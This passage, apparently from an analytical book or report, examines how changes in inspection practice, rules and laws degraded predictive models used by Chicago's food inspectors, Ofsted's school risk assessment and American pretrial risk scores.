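The difference between the groups of inspectors is too large for chance to explain. Some difference was inevitable, because the city grouped inspectors by how often they cited critical violations. But if three dozen inspectors had split the training inspections equally, each would have made about 470, and chance alone would have left most of their citation rates within about three percentage points of the average.

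If the purple group had cited critical violations at the brown group's rate, its 1,174 inspections would have produced about 28 with a critical violation instead of 477. The total would have dropped from about 2,400 to about 1,950, and the overall rate from 14.1% to 11.4%, without a change in any kitchen. A department could produce the same drop by replacing a few strict inspectors with lenient ones.

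This calculation assumes that the groups differ in strictness, but purple inspectors might instead have been visiting worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues checked this by comparing visits to the same restaurants by inspectors from different groups. When a purple inspector visited after a brown one, restaurants went from a clean report to a critical violation much more often than the reverse. When a brown inspector visited after a purple one, the change from a critical violation to a clean report was more common. A general trend in hygiene could not produce both patterns. The other groups fell between these two, in the order of their citation rates.

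There is less evidence on the two extreme groups, purple and brown, than the neat order suggests. About 80% of the brown group's inspections were in the Northwest, Southwest, Far Southwest and West regions of the city, where the purple group made only 8 of its 1,277 (a count that includes the test period), so direct comparisons between the two must come mostly from a few neighbourhoods. But the groups in between overlap much more, so strictness probably accounts for most of the gap.

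An inspector can be lenient without being careless. Singh and colleagues point out that inspectors have discretion, and that some prefer to teach the owner or help fix a problem on the spot. The database then shows no critical violation, so the effect on a model is the same as if the inspector had missed the problem.

The differences in strictness cast doubt on the simulated gain of 7.4 days. Based on the figures in the table, sorting the training inspections only by the inspector's group, with purple first and brown last, puts 76% of those with a critical violation in the first half. The full model put 69% there in the test. A schedule can therefore look this good without using any information about the restaurants. The two percentages come from different periods, so the comparison doesn't show that the other ten features are useless.

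The department couldn't follow such a schedule anyway because, as Singh and colleagues note, the purple inspectors would do all their visits early and then have nothing to do. If it spread the work by giving some of those visits to other inspectors, they would presumably not record many of the early violations.

The inspectors' habits also affected which neighbourhoods would benefit. Purple inspectors worked mainly in the north and centre of the city. Singh and colleagues reran the scheduling exercise over sixteen 60-day periods and compared how soon inspectors would find critical violations in each of nine regions. Under the original schedule, the times were similar across regions. Under the model's schedule, inspectors would find violations sooner than the city average in four regions, but at least ten days later than average in two of the other five.

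Dropping the inspector features and refitting the model narrowed the differences between the groups but did not clearly narrow those between regions. Singh and colleagues think the remaining features are correlated with the inspector's group, so the model still picks up some of the same information. Three training methods designed to produce fairer predictions also left substantial gaps between regions.

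Two changes in how the department would use the original model worked better overall. The first switched off the inspector features when ranking restaurants, but still left a sizeable gap between the purple and brown groups. The second sorted each group's visits by predicted risk and kept each group's daily number of visits the same. This almost eliminated the differences between purple and brown, and it still found violations sooner than the original schedule did. It works because strictness is roughly constant within a group, so citations rank that group's restaurants in roughly the right order.

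### Why citations rose after 2015

Kannan and colleagues compared citation rates before and after January 2015, using 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections from January 2010 to June 2018. They reasoned that if the model led inspectors to bad kitchens sooner, customers would have less to complain about, and inspectors answering complaints would find critical violations no more often than before. But citation rates rose in both kinds of inspection. In routine inspections, critical violations for food temperature, food storage, staff hygiene, toilets and hand-washing facilities became more common, while those for cross-contamination became less common.

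Kannan and colleagues suggested to the department that the mix of restaurants might have changed as some opened and others closed after 2015, or that better training might have made inspectors stricter. Department staff had not been comparing the rates in this way. They replied that the rise could be due to changes they had made to the inspection programme after feedback from the state department of public health. Thompson reports that a 2012 state review found the city out of compliance with state inspection requirements, but it is unclear from either account whether this review led to the changes.

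Figures that the Chicago Department of Public Health (2019) presented to the city's Board of Health cover routine inspections in the first quarter of each year. The percentages below follow from its counts. (For 2017 the department printed 19.2%, which doesn't match them.)

| First quarter | Routine inspections | With a critical violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2,863 | 365 | 12.7% |
| 2014 | 2,724 | 415 | 15.2% |
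| 2015 | 2,520 | 420 | 16.7% |
| 2016 | 2,506 | 433 | 17.3% |
| 2017 | 2,648 | 484 | 18.3% |
| 2018 | 2,413 | 468 | 19.4% |

The largest increase, from 2013 to 2014, came before the department started using the model. The figures from 2015 onwards are harder to interpret because the department used the model to inspect risky restaurants earlier in the year, which alone would raise the first-quarter rate and lower the rate later on. Gerrin Cheek Butler, the department's director of food protection, told Thompson in 2016 that inspectors were now finding more critical and serious violations in the first quarter.

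Reordering would leave the rate for the whole year unchanged only if inspectors eventually got to every restaurant. They didn't. In an audit of the department, the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that only 43.9% of high-risk establishments had both of their required inspections in 2015. If the restaurants that missed out were mostly ones with low scores, the citation rate would have gone up for the whole year with no change in kitchens or inspectors. (Restaurants without a visit also add nothing to the next round of training data, which is one way for a feedback loop to start.)

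The complaint inspections are therefore better evidence of greater strictness, because customers' complaints prompt them and the model has no part in choosing them. The department's 2019 slides also list "sanitarian standardization" among its recent achievements ("sanitarian" is the city's word for an inspector). The slides and the staff's own explanation make a change in inspection practice the most likely cause, although nobody has measured how much of the rise it accounts for. Kannan and colleagues add that the health department could count a rising citation rate as a success, because inspectors are catching violations, or as a failure, because inspections are meant to reduce violations.

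The rise would first have worsened the model's calibration. At the training rate of 14.1%, inspectors would have recorded a critical violation in about 340 of the 2,413 inspections in the first quarter of 2018, but they did so in 468. This comparison overstates the model's error, because restaurants near the front of the queue should be riskier than average and the model would have predicted more than 14.1% for them.

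The uneven rise also put the ranking at risk. A restaurant prone to temperature problems became more likely to receive a critical citation, while one prone to cross-contamination became less likely. Standardization could have done more damage. If training had brought purple and brown inspectors to the same standard, the old coefficients would still have made the predicted odds 17.5 times higher for one group than for the other. The city's public data doesn't identify individual inspectors, so outsiders can't check whether the groups converged.

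### The food code of July 2018

The new code changed the model's data in several ways on the same day. According to the summary for restaurant owners in the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Chicago Food Code Major Changes*, the code renamed critical violations "priority" violations, serious ones "priority foundation" and minor ones "core".

The renaming affects the target and two of the features. A program that searches the records for critical violations will find none after June 2018, so every restaurant will appear to have passed. At the next round of visits, the features for past critical and serious violations will also be zero for every restaurant. An analyst would notice this quickly and could fix it by translating the names.

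The item numbers could cause an error that is harder to spot. The old form numbered its critical violations 1 to 14, and number 3 was food temperature. The checklist in the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Understand Health Code Requirements for Food Establishments* instead uses number 3 for managers' and employees' knowledge of their health responsibilities, and numbers 21 and 22 for hot and cold holding temperatures. A program that still treated items 1 to 14 as critical would run without an error message, but it would count missing paperwork as critical and leave out food temperature, the most common critical violation under the old code.

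Something similar may have happened at Chicago Restaurant Inspections (2019), a website that republishes the city's records. In April 2019 an inspector cited a restaurant under item 3 for having no employee health policy and classed this as a priority foundation violation, the category that replaced "serious". The website labels the violation "critical", which is what item 3 would be under the old numbering.

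The number of possible violations also rose from 45 to 63. New requirements included a written health policy for staff and a written procedure for cleaning up after someone vomits. The target is whether an inspection finds *at least one* top-class violation, so adding items to that class can only raise the rate. If inspectors cited a new item in 5% of the visits that would otherwise have had no top-class violation, the overall rate would rise from 14.1% to 18.4%. New items in the middle class would not affect the target, but they would change the feature for past serious violations one inspection later.

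The temperature limits, by contrast, became looser. The new code lowered the minimum for hot food from 140°F to 135°F and raised the maximum for cold food from 40°F to 41°F. Soup held at 137°F was a critical violation in June but legal in July. The food at 118°F that earned a restaurant a critical citation in front of Thompson's camera would break either rule. Both changes lower the share of restaurants in violation, and they affect the most common type of critical violation. Kannan and colleagues found food-temperature violations in 9.3% of routine inspections from 2010 to June 2018, twice as many as any other critical violation.

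The model's features reflect the old temperature limits for a while after the change. If a restaurant was cited for soup at 137°F at its last inspection before July, the features for its next inspection still include a past critical violation, although the new code allows soup at that temperature. The number of restaurants affected depends on how many cited temperatures were between the old and new limits. The city's public data include the inspectors' written comments, so an analyst could count these cases where the comments give the temperature.

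The department also decided not to issue citations for breaches of new requirements at an establishment's first inspection after 1 July. The owner had 90 days to fix the breach, or had to fix it immediately if there was an imminent threat to public health. In the recorded-rate formula, this policy set strictness to zero for these breaches during one visit per establishment.

This exemption ended at different times for different establishments. High-risk establishments are due for two inspections a year, medium-risk ones for one a year and low-risk ones for one every other year. A restaurant could therefore reach its second visit, when citations applied, by early 2019, while a bar might not reach it until well into 2020, or later if the department was still behind schedule. During that time, the strictness of inspections varied with the risk category. A second exemption then covered new requirements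 at the first inspection after 1 February 2019, according to the Chicago Department of Public Health's *Chicago Food Code Major Changes* (2019).

How the analyst defines the target determines whether the exemption changes it. The inspector who found no health policy in April 2019 listed the violation and added that there was no citation. An analyst who counts listed violations would include such a case if it belonged to the top class, but one who counts citations would not.

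Two other changes could affect the records in ways that are hard to predict. First, inspectors now mark most items as either in or out of compliance. Kannan and colleagues expect this to make inspectors more consistent, and it may also lead them to check items they used to skip. Second, equipment from before July 2018 counts as compliant if it works well and doesn't harm food safety, but newer equipment has to meet the new rules. Two restaurants with the same sink can therefore get different results. The model doesn't include the age of the equipment, but it does include the age of the business licence, and the link between licence age and violations may have changed.

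Some of these changes raise the citation rate and others lower it, so the overall rate could have stayed near its old level even if inspectors were citing different restaurants. A steady rate after July 2018 would therefore not have proved that the model still worked.

Kannan and colleagues proposed that the department rebuild the model by matching each old violation code to its nearest new one, training on the translated history and keeping the most recent year to check the results. They also considered fitting a new model only to inspections under the new code, but there was only about a year of these when they wrote. Some places were due for a visit only every second year, so many had no earlier inspection under the new code to supply the features for past violations.

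Such a translation works for items where only the name or number changed. Translating old citations for food temperature also requires the actual readings, and new requirements have no past citations to translate. The year set aside for checking the model would have been the first year of the new code. Many establishments were having their exempt first inspection that year, so a model that correctly predicted breaches of the new requirements would have looked wrong.

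### What became of the model

Nobody appears to have published the model's accuracy under the new food code, or the accuracy of a successor trained on translated records. The last change to the model's public source code was on 15 April 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *food-inspections-evaluation*. The City of Chicago's *Food Inspections* dataset now includes a note that the July 2018 change affects the data, and the city offers a separate view with only the later inspections.

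It is also unclear whether the department still uses the model. In October 2021 the manager of food protection gave a presentation on how the department sets its priorities, *Food Protection Services and Health Code Enforcement* (Castañeda, 2021). It lists suspected food poisoning first, followed by licence inspections, complaints, re-inspections and routine visits. It describes risk categories based on the type of food and how a kitchen prepares it, and does not mention a predictive model. The department could still have been using one to order the routine visits.

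Staff changes would have weakened the inspector features anyway. After the inspector general's audit, CBS News reported that the city expected to add 20 inspectors to its 38. New inspectors have no citation history, so the city would have had no basis for placing them in one of the six groups. By October 2021, the department had 25 inspectors and 14 vacancies.

The pandemic then changed the records again. Castañeda reports that 28% of all inspections, including re-inspections, ended in an outright pass in 2019, and 45% did in 2020. The share that passed with conditions, meaning the establishment corrected violations during the visit, fell from 48% to 30%, while the share that failed hardly changed. Over the same period, full inspections of high-risk establishments fell from 7,402 to 5,573, and those of low-risk establishments rose from 317 to 799. Some of the improvement may reflect this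 change in which places inspectors visited. Kitchens may also have been cleaner, or inspectors more lenient with struggling owners.

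## School inspections in England

From 2018, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, used machine learning to predict whether a school graded "good" would get a lower grade at its next inspection. In 2024 it stopped giving schools an overall grade, so the outcome that the model predicted no longer existed. This was a bigger change than Chicago's new food code, which renamed the outcome that the city's model predicted. In April 2024, Ofsted (2024) still described its model as its most notable use of AI.

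### From exam results to a risk score

Until 2024, inspectors gave each state school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. The model's target was y = 1 if a good school fell to one of the two lowest grades and y = 0 if it stayed good or became outstanding.

Ofsted had made such predictions before. Ofsted's *Methodology note* (2015) describes statistical models that were fitted to the previous year's grades and used test results, absence and the school's previous grade as inputs. Tes' *Ofsted to use artificial-intelligence algorithm* (2018) reported that Ofsted would switch to machine learning from the summer term of 2018. According to Tes' *Computers ‘not making decisions’ on Ofsted inspections* (2018), Sean Harford, Ofsted's national director of education, wrote that the risk assessment had changed very little.

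The July 2023 version of Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools* describes the method most fully. Ofsted started with the known outcomes of the previous academic year's inspections. For the inspected schools, it gathered background data, exam results and subject entries, the annual census of school staff, complaints, and answers to Parent View, its questionnaire for parents.

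An algorithm then built decision trees from the data. A decision tree sorts schools by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exam results are below a certain level and, if so, whether many teachers have left. Schools with the same answers end up on the same branch. The share of them that declined becomes the estimated risk of decline for any new school on that branch. Ofsted picked the most accurate trees and tested them on inspections from a different period. It then entered each school's latest data to get a "raw risk score" between 0 and 1.

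Senior inspectors reviewed the scores before choosing the type of inspection. They also looked at recent visits, complaints, statutory warning notices and signs of gaming, such as unusually high numbers of pupils joining or leaving. A school at greater risk was more likely to get a graded inspection, in which inspectors award every grade afresh. Most other schools got an ungraded inspection, which checks that the school is still good.

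Ofsted changed the details over the years. The table combines the 2018 text, as quoted in Leading Learner's *Ofsted’s New Good and Outstanding Risk Assessment Machine* (2018), with Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology* (2019) and the two later versions.

| Version | Training inspections | Inputs | Schools scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2016/17 | Results, staff census, Parent View | Good and outstanding |
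| September 2019 | 2017/18 | Results, staff census, Parent View | Good and outstanding |
| November 2021 | 2018/19 | Results, staff census, background data | Good |
| July 2023 | Previous academic year | Results and subject entries, staff census, background data, complaints, Parent View | Good |

### Published accuracy figures

Ofsted gave no accuracy figures in the 2019, 2021 or 2023 versions. The best available figures come from outsiders who built their own models.

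The Behavioural Insights Team's *Using Data Science in Policy* (2017) describes a model that used public data from the year before each inspection to predict the results of full reinspections of schools rated good. The model combined many decision trees. Of the schools that fell below good, 65% were among the 10% that the model rated riskiest, and 87% were among the riskiest 20%. If 1,000 good schools were due for inspection and 100 of them would fall below good, the model's 100 riskiest schools would include 65 of those, while a random choice of 100 schools would include about 10.

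That result is impressive, but it is for a different model, which the team made clear Ofsted was not using. The data came from before 2015, and all the changes described below came later. Some of the model's predictors also look fragile. For example, schools that had failed to supply some types of information to the government were more likely to do badly, but that pattern would disappear if the government began collecting the information automatically.

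In *Can Machine Learning Help Identify Underperforming Schools?*, Tierney, Luard and McCarthy (2025) compared five prediction methods on 2,132 secondary schools whose latest full inspection took place between 2011 and 2019. All five did better than chance, and logistic regression did better than a random forest, which averages many decision trees. But they split the schools into training and test halves at random, so if the link between results and grades changed in 2016, it changed in both halves and the test could not detect it. Ofsted tests on a different period from the one used for training, which is a better way to detect such a change.

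The models also used information that Ofsted could not have known in advance about whether an inspection had started as a short visit and turned into a full one. Inspectors extended a visit when they found signs that the grade might be wrong, so this input already contained part of the result the models were meant to predict.

Leading Learner objected to the grades themselves, because nobody had tested the reliability of the 2016/17 inspections Ofsted used to train its model. If two teams of inspectors would grade the same school differently, as pairs of inspectors in Seattle did with restaurants, a model can predict grades well and still be a poor guide to school quality.

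### A new rule for short inspections

Ofsted's inspection rules also determined which declines in school quality it recorded. From September 2015, most schools rated good received a one-day short inspection, which could not change their grade. If inspectors found evidence that a school might no longer be good, they converted the visit into a full inspection.

In January 2018 Ofsted narrowed this rule. Inspectors would now convert a visit only if they had serious concerns about safeguarding or behaviour, or thought the education had become inadequate. A school with lesser problems kept its grade until a full inspection, typically within two years.

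Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2018* reports that inspectors converted 22% of short inspections of good schools to full inspections in September and October 2017, 21% in November and December, and 1% from January to March 2018. Schools can't have improved enough between December and January to explain the drop. In the recorded-rate formula, strictness towards a moderate decline fell almost to zero at the first visit, and the lower grade might appear in the records two years late.

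This happened halfway through 2017/18, the year on which Ofsted trained the 2019 version of its model. Ofsted's description of that version does not explain how the training data coded short inspections that inspectors did not convert to full ones. Ofsted's official statistics count such schools as keeping their grade. If the training data did the same, a school with moderate weaknesses could count as a decline in December and an identical school as good in January. If Ofsted trained the model only on full inspections, it avoided this inconsistency, but the data came mainly from schools that already looked risky, a problem known as selective labels.

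The risk assessment itself had also begun to influence the records. From November 2017, Ofsted could send around 20% of good schools straight to a full inspection if the assessment suggested that they would lose their grade. Short inspections fell from 96% of all inspections of good schools in September and October to 76% between November and April. A school that looked risky now got the kind of visit that could lower its grade, and a school that looked safe got a visit that, after January, rarely could. Training the next model on these outcomes would create a feedback loop, even though inspectors did not see the scores. (An inspector sent to do a full inspection of a good school could probably guess that its score was high.)

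Even Ofsted can misread such changes. Its *Maintained schools and academies inspections and outcomes as at 31 December 2017* (2018) reported that conversions from short to full inspections had fallen from 29% in the previous school year to 21%. It attributed this partly to a new policy of sending risky schools straight to full inspections, which would leave safer schools in the short-inspection group. But later figures put the rate at 22% in September and October, before the policy began, so most of the fall must have had another cause.

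In 2018 Ofsted also extended the usual time before it reinspected a good school from three years to four, according to Tes. Suppose 5% of good schools slip below the standard each year and none recover. About 14% will have slipped after three years, and about 19% after four. A model trained on three-year gaps would then underestimate the risk that a school had slipped, unless the length of the gap was one of its inputs. This is a concept shift, and retraining would correct the model once the data included enough four-year gaps.

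### New tests and performance measures

In 2016, the government changed how it measured schools' results. The table compares the inputs that Ofsted listed in 2015 with the newer measures in three government guides: *Primary school accountability in 2016*, *Progress 8 measure in 2016* (2014) and *Secondary accountability measures* (2019). GCSEs are the exams that pupils take at 16.

| | Ofsted's inputs in 2015 | Government measures from 2016 |
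|---|---|---|
| Primary attainment | Average points; share reaching Level 4 in reading, writing and mathematics | Share reaching the "expected standard" in reading, writing and mathematics |
| Primary progress | Value-added score; share making expected progress | New progress measures |
| Secondary attainment | Share with five GCSEs at A* to C, including English and mathematics | Attainment 8; later also the share with grade 5 or above in English and mathematics |
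| Secondary progress | Value-added score; share making expected progress in English and in mathematics | Progress 8, which compares pupils with others who had similar primary results |

This is a feature shift, and treating the two sets of measures as equivalent would be risky. Suppose a decision tree classes primary schools as high-risk if fewer than 65% of pupils reach Level 4. If an analyst applied that cut-off to a harder "expected standard", the tree would class many more schools as high-risk even though their teaching was no worse.

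Annual retraining is a good defence against changes in the measures used to predict inspection grades. Ofsted said in 2015 that its inputs could vary from year to year, depending on which measures the government produced and whether they helped to predict grades. When a new measure arrived, retraining could capture how it related to grades without anyone having to convert old scores into new ones.

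The defence takes effect after a delay. The government planned to publish the 2017 results in December for primary schools and January for secondary schools, according to its *School and college performance tables 2017 Statement of intent*. If the 2016 tables came out at similar times, the published tables contained only old measures for schools inspected in autumn 2016, but new ones for schools inspected the following spring. The first machine-learning model, trained on 2016/17, may have had to combine old and new measures.

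The 2019 version had a similar gap. Ofsted trained it on inspections from 2017/18, which took place before the 2018 results existed, and then applied it to those results. In the meantime, the government had changed how Progress 8 treats pupils with extremely negative scores. The column kept its name, as Florida's count of risk-factor violations did. The change probably mattered only where a few very low scores had pulled down a school's average.

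In Tierney and colleagues' models, the two strongest predictors were the share of pupils with five GCSEs at A* to C and the same pupils' earlier results at primary school. By 2019 the five-GCSE measure was no longer one of the government's headline measures. The change therefore affected inputs that probably mattered a great deal. The new measures may have predicted grades just as well, so Ofsted's predictions did not necessarily get worse. Ofsted has not published the comparison of accuracy before and after the change that would be needed to find out.

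### Two years without exams

During the pandemic, the government cancelled the national tests and exams of 2020 and 2021, and Ofsted paused routine inspections. The pause left Ofsted without new inspection outcomes for retraining its model. The November 2021 version of its methodology still used inspections from 2018/19, the latest full year available.

A new framework changed inspectors' criteria in September 2019. Tierney and colleagues explain that inspectors had previously graded leadership, teaching, pupils' behaviour and welfare, and pupils' outcomes before deciding on the overall grade. A model trained on 2018/19 data had learned only from grades given under the old criteria, but had to predict grades under the new ones. If the new framework gave exam results less weight, schools with poor results but good teaching were less likely to receive a poor grade than the model estimated.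 That would be a concept shift, and in normal times retraining would have begun to correct it within a year or so.

Ofsted may have had the data to measure how much accuracy the model lost under the new inspection framework. Inspectors had used the framework for about two terms before the pandemic stopped inspections, and Ofsted could have checked a model trained on 2018/19 data against those inspections. Ofsted tested the model on a different period but did not specify which one or give the result.

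The cancelled exams affected the model's inputs. Ofsted entered each school's "latest" performance data but did not explain what "latest" meant for the years without exams. If it used results from 2019, the data described pupils from two summers earlier instead of the previous summer, and many of those pupils had left. If it used teachers' assessments, the input was now a different kind of measure. Either change would be a feature shift. The relation between results and later decline may also have changed, since schools had been closed to most pupils for months. By July 2023 Ofsted was again training the model on the previous year's inspections.

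### The return of outstanding schools

Outstanding schools used to be exempt from routine inspection. Inspectors went back only if there were concerns about, for example, performance or safeguarding, and the risk model helped to identify such schools. But the model's target was whether a school was "good or better". An outstanding school that had become good still met that target, so the model could not learn to detect schools that no longer deserved their outstanding grade.

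The records were also unreliable for estimating how many such schools there were. In the data of Tierney and colleagues, almost nine in ten secondary schools graded outstanding at one full inspection were good or outstanding at the next. Inspectors had chosen many of these schools because of concerns, so schools they had not revisited may have been doing better. But those schools could also have declined for years without anyone noticing. In 2019, Ofsted tried to allow for this by considering, outside the algorithm, when an exempt school was last inspected and under which framework.

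In November 2021 Ofsted changed the title of its methodology because outstanding schools were no longer exempt from routine inspection. Inspectors now had to visit these schools whether or not anyone had raised a concern. This change in selection would probably be a concept shift for a model of outstanding schools, because senior inspectors had previously chosen which schools to inspect partly on information that the model lacked.

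Ofsted avoided the problem by scoring only good schools from then on, but the end of the exemption could still affect the model indirectly. When inspectors downgraded an outstanding school to good, the model would score it before its next inspection. These schools probably had different results and pupils from long-standing good schools, which is a covariate shift. A recently downgraded school may also be more likely to decline again than a stable one with the same exam results.

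### The end of the overall grade

In its September 2025 response to a public consultation, Ofsted said that about 90% of schools had been rated good or outstanding when it dropped the overall grade. Those two grades therefore described most of a very varied school system. After dropping the overall grade, Ofsted continued graded and ungraded inspections for another year under its *School inspection handbook*.

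Inspectors began using report cards on 10 November 2025. They now give one of five grades, from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional", to each of six core areas: inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and well-being, and leadership and governance. They judge safeguarding as either "met" or "not met".

Once Ofsted stopped awarding the overall grade, new inspections no longer produced y, the outcome the model predicted. Analysts therefore could not re-estimate P(y|x) from new cases, as they can after an ordinary concept shift. The old model could still give a school a risk score of 0.3, but analysts could not check that score against later inspections. The model also covered only schools whose last overall grade was good, and new inspections could no longer add schools to that group.

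Ofsted also ended ungraded inspections of state schools with the November 2025 reforms. It no longer had to choose between a graded and an ungraded visit, which was the decision the model supported, so even a perfectly accurate model would not have been useful for this purpose.

A modeller could define a new target, such as at least one core area below the "expected standard". Suppose each of the six areas has a 5% chance of falling below it. If the same schools fall below it in every area, 5% of schools meet the definition, but if the areas are independent, about 26% do. The old grades are also of little use for training a new model, because no point on the new scale clearly matches the old boundary between good and requires improvement.

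New training data will take time to build up. A model that predicts decline needs two inspections of the same school, and Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2025) sets the normal interval between inspections at about four years. On that timetable, most schools won't have two full sets of new grades until late 2029 or later. Irwin Mitchell's *Understanding Ofsted's reforms* also reports that Ofsted planned to give priority to volunteers in the first weeks, and these schools are unlikely to be typical.

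Ofsted has withdrawn the methodology for good schools as out of date. Its notice directs readers to the new toolkit and operating guides, which it published on 9 September 2025, so Ofsted probably withdrew the methodology between that date and the switch to report cards in November, or soon after. It also withdrew its *Risk assessment methodology for further education and skills providers*. But it updated the equivalent for teacher training, *Risk assessment methodology* (2020), on 5 November 2025, so it had not given up risk assessment altogether.

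Ofsted does not appear to have published a successor to the schools model. The regular cycle, monitoring visits to schools that need to improve, and extra visits when concerns arise now determine much of Ofsted's choice of schools to inspect. Ofsted could still use risk scores to decide which schools come first in the cycle. Gloucestershire County Council's *Updates to Ofsted Education Inspections (from September 2026)* (2026) mentions a new "similar schools" data model for attainment, but this appears to compare results rather than predict inspections.

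Ofsted aims to revise its inspection materials every September and publish the changes in advance, according to *What you need to know about the September 2026 updates* (2026). Modellers would therefore know when to expect a shift. But if Ofsted went back to training a model on the previous year's inspections, the training data would always reflect materials that inspectors had just stopped using.

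## Legal and enforcement changes in courts and child protection

Ofsted's reforms abolished the outcome that its model predicted. American courts and child protection agencies still record the outcomes that their models predict, but new laws and enforcement practices can change how often those outcomes occur among people with the same recorded characteristics.

A defendant released before trial may miss a court date or commit a new offence. To help judges decide whom to release, many courts use a pretrial risk score, which estimates the chance of a missed court date, a new arrest or both.

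### Scores from before a bail reform

Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue that scores fitted before a bail reform overstate risk after it, and they call the results "zombie predictions". Suppose analysts fit a score to defendants who had to keep track of their own court dates. The court then starts sending reminders, and fewer people forget. A defendant with a given age and criminal record is now less likely to miss court but still gets the old score. This is a concept shift, and a judge who trusts the score may jail people who would have turned up. (Because of selective labels, the records never reveal the mistake.)

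*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports how much a redesigned summons form affected court attendance in New York City. People there who receive a criminal summons for a minor offence, such as disorderly conduct, must usually appear in court 60 to 90 days later. About 40% used to miss the date. The old form gave the date near the bottom and warned only on the back that missing it would lead to an arrest warrant. The new form put the date and place at the top and the warning on the front.

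Police officers switched to the new form at different times between March and August 2016, often when their pads of old forms ran out. The researchers could therefore compare the last people to get the old form from each officer with the first to get the new one. The share who missed court fell from 47% with the old form to 40.8% with the new one.

Based on their records, people who received the old form and people who received the new one had the same predicted chance of missing court. A risk score that used those records and was calibrated to the old form would therefore have been about 15% too high for people with the new one. This is good evidence for the mechanism that Koepke and Robinson describe.

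In a second trial, Fishbane and colleagues took people who had received the new form and provided a phone number, and randomly assigned them to get text messages or none. The messages lowered the share who missed court from 37.9% to 29.9%. Messages that only helped people make a plan to attend cut the rate by 6 percentage points, while those that also warned of a warrant cut it by 9.9 points. An analyst correcting an old score would therefore need to know how the court worded its reminders.

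The effect on a whole court system can be much smaller than in a trial. Only about 11% of the people with new forms gave a phone number. If all of them received messages and their rate of missed court dates fell by 8 percentage points, the overall rate would fall by 0.9 points.

The trials also involved minor cases in which the police typically don't arrest anyone and courts don't set bail. Defendants facing serious charges may miss court for other reasons, so the trials don't show how much reminders would lower their risk. Even so, pretrial scores can stay in use long enough for small changes to add up. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed its score for missed court dates in 2003 and used it without an update until 2020 (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023, *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*).

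If reminders lower everyone's risk by the same proportion, the score overstates that risk but still ranks defendants correctly. Fishbane and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the new form and the messages helped people in poorer neighbourhoods more. Suppose defendants from poorer areas used to miss 45% of their court dates and others 42%, and reminders lower these rates by 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. The poorer group now misses 35% and the other group 37%, so a score that still rates the poorer group as riskier ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

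Reminders can also affect predictions of new arrests. Someone who misses a summons date gets an open warrant, which makes a later encounter with the police more likely to end in an arrest. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and messages prevented at least 30,000 warrants over three years. Some later arrests would then not have happened, even if people had changed nothing but their attendance at court.

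A bail reform can raise the overall rate of missed court dates while lowering each defendant's risk of missing one. Suppose a court used to release 600 of every 1,000 defendants, and 20% of those released missed a date. After a reform, it releases 900, including 300 riskier people who would have had a 40% risk of missing a date under the old conditions. The reform also introduces reminders that cut every defendant's risk by 21%, to 15.8% for the first group and 31.6% for the second. The overall rate still rises from 20% to 21.1%.

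A state that compared its overall appearance rates would conclude that the old score had become slightly too optimistic, when it was too pessimistic about everyone. Appearance rates from before and after New Jersey's 2017 bail reform therefore can't by themselves test the argument about zombie predictions. A fair test would compare people with the same recorded features, but it could still give the wrong answer if judges had used unrecorded information to decide whom to hold before the reform.

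### Two generations in Chicago

Arrests depend on the police as well as on the person, so a prediction of arrest can fail when either changes. Montana and colleagues tested this with the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, a study that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of the city's children. They followed 1,057 participants in two cohorts, one born between 1979 and 1988 and the other in the mid-1990s. They used Illinois records up to 2020 to check whether each person had an arrest between the ages of 17 and 24.

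They fitted models to the older cohort and applied them to the younger one. The simpler model was a logistic regression on sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the main caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The larger model used 35 features, including household income and neighbourhood crime. It was fitted with the lasso, a variant of logistic regression that shrinks coefficients to keep the model from fitting noise in the training data.

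| | Simpler model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction for younger cohort | 89% | 56% |

Multiplying the predictions by the calibration slope gives the actual arrest rate, so a perfect model has a slope of 1. The simpler model had a slope of 0.53 for the younger cohort, so people to whom it gave a 50% chance of arrest had an actual chance of about 27%. Its predictions were 1/0.53, or 1.89, times the actual rate, which makes them 89% too high, as shown in the table. Other model types gave similar results.

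The larger model's AUC barely fell, although its predictions were 56% too high. A revalidation that reported only the AUC could therefore miss a large error in a pretrial tool such as the Public Safety Assessment, a points score that many American courts use. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories over the last quarter-century*, which studied the same Chicago cohorts, argues that errors in the level of risk matter more for criminal justice policy than errors in ranking. Even the people a model correctly ranks as riskiest may no longer pose a high risk.

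The ranking had changed too. Montana and colleagues fitted a second set of models to the younger cohort and compared how the two sets ranked its members. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's riskiest quarter were also in the other's. The overlap between different model types fitted to the older cohort was 65 to 98%, so they concluded that the difference between generations had caused most of the disagreement.

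That comparison probably exaggerates how much the ranking had changed. The different model types were trained on the same older participants, so they shared any chance patterns in that group's data, whereas the models for the two generations were trained on different people. The younger cohort's coefficients were also less precise, with standard errors typically about 50% larger, which alone would change the ranking.

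Still, some coefficients changed by more than chance would easily explain. Having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver lowered the predicted risk of arrest in the older cohort (coefficient −0.498) but raised it in the younger cohort (0.453). Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor, while being male and having low self-control mattered about as much as before. Lowering every prediction by the same factor would have fixed the average error but left these relationships wrong.

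Pretrial scores usually rely heavily on criminal history, so the researchers tested whether including it would prevent overprediction. They added whether the police had arrested a person at 17 or 18, and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes for the younger cohort rose to 0.60 and 0.74, but the models still overpredicted by about 67% and 35%. The researchers also found overprediction within each racial group they examined and among people with very low self-control.

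These participants came from the general population, but most court tools score people the police have already arrested. Montana and colleagues expect a similar problem with those tools but call for separate tests.

### Less crime or fewer arrests

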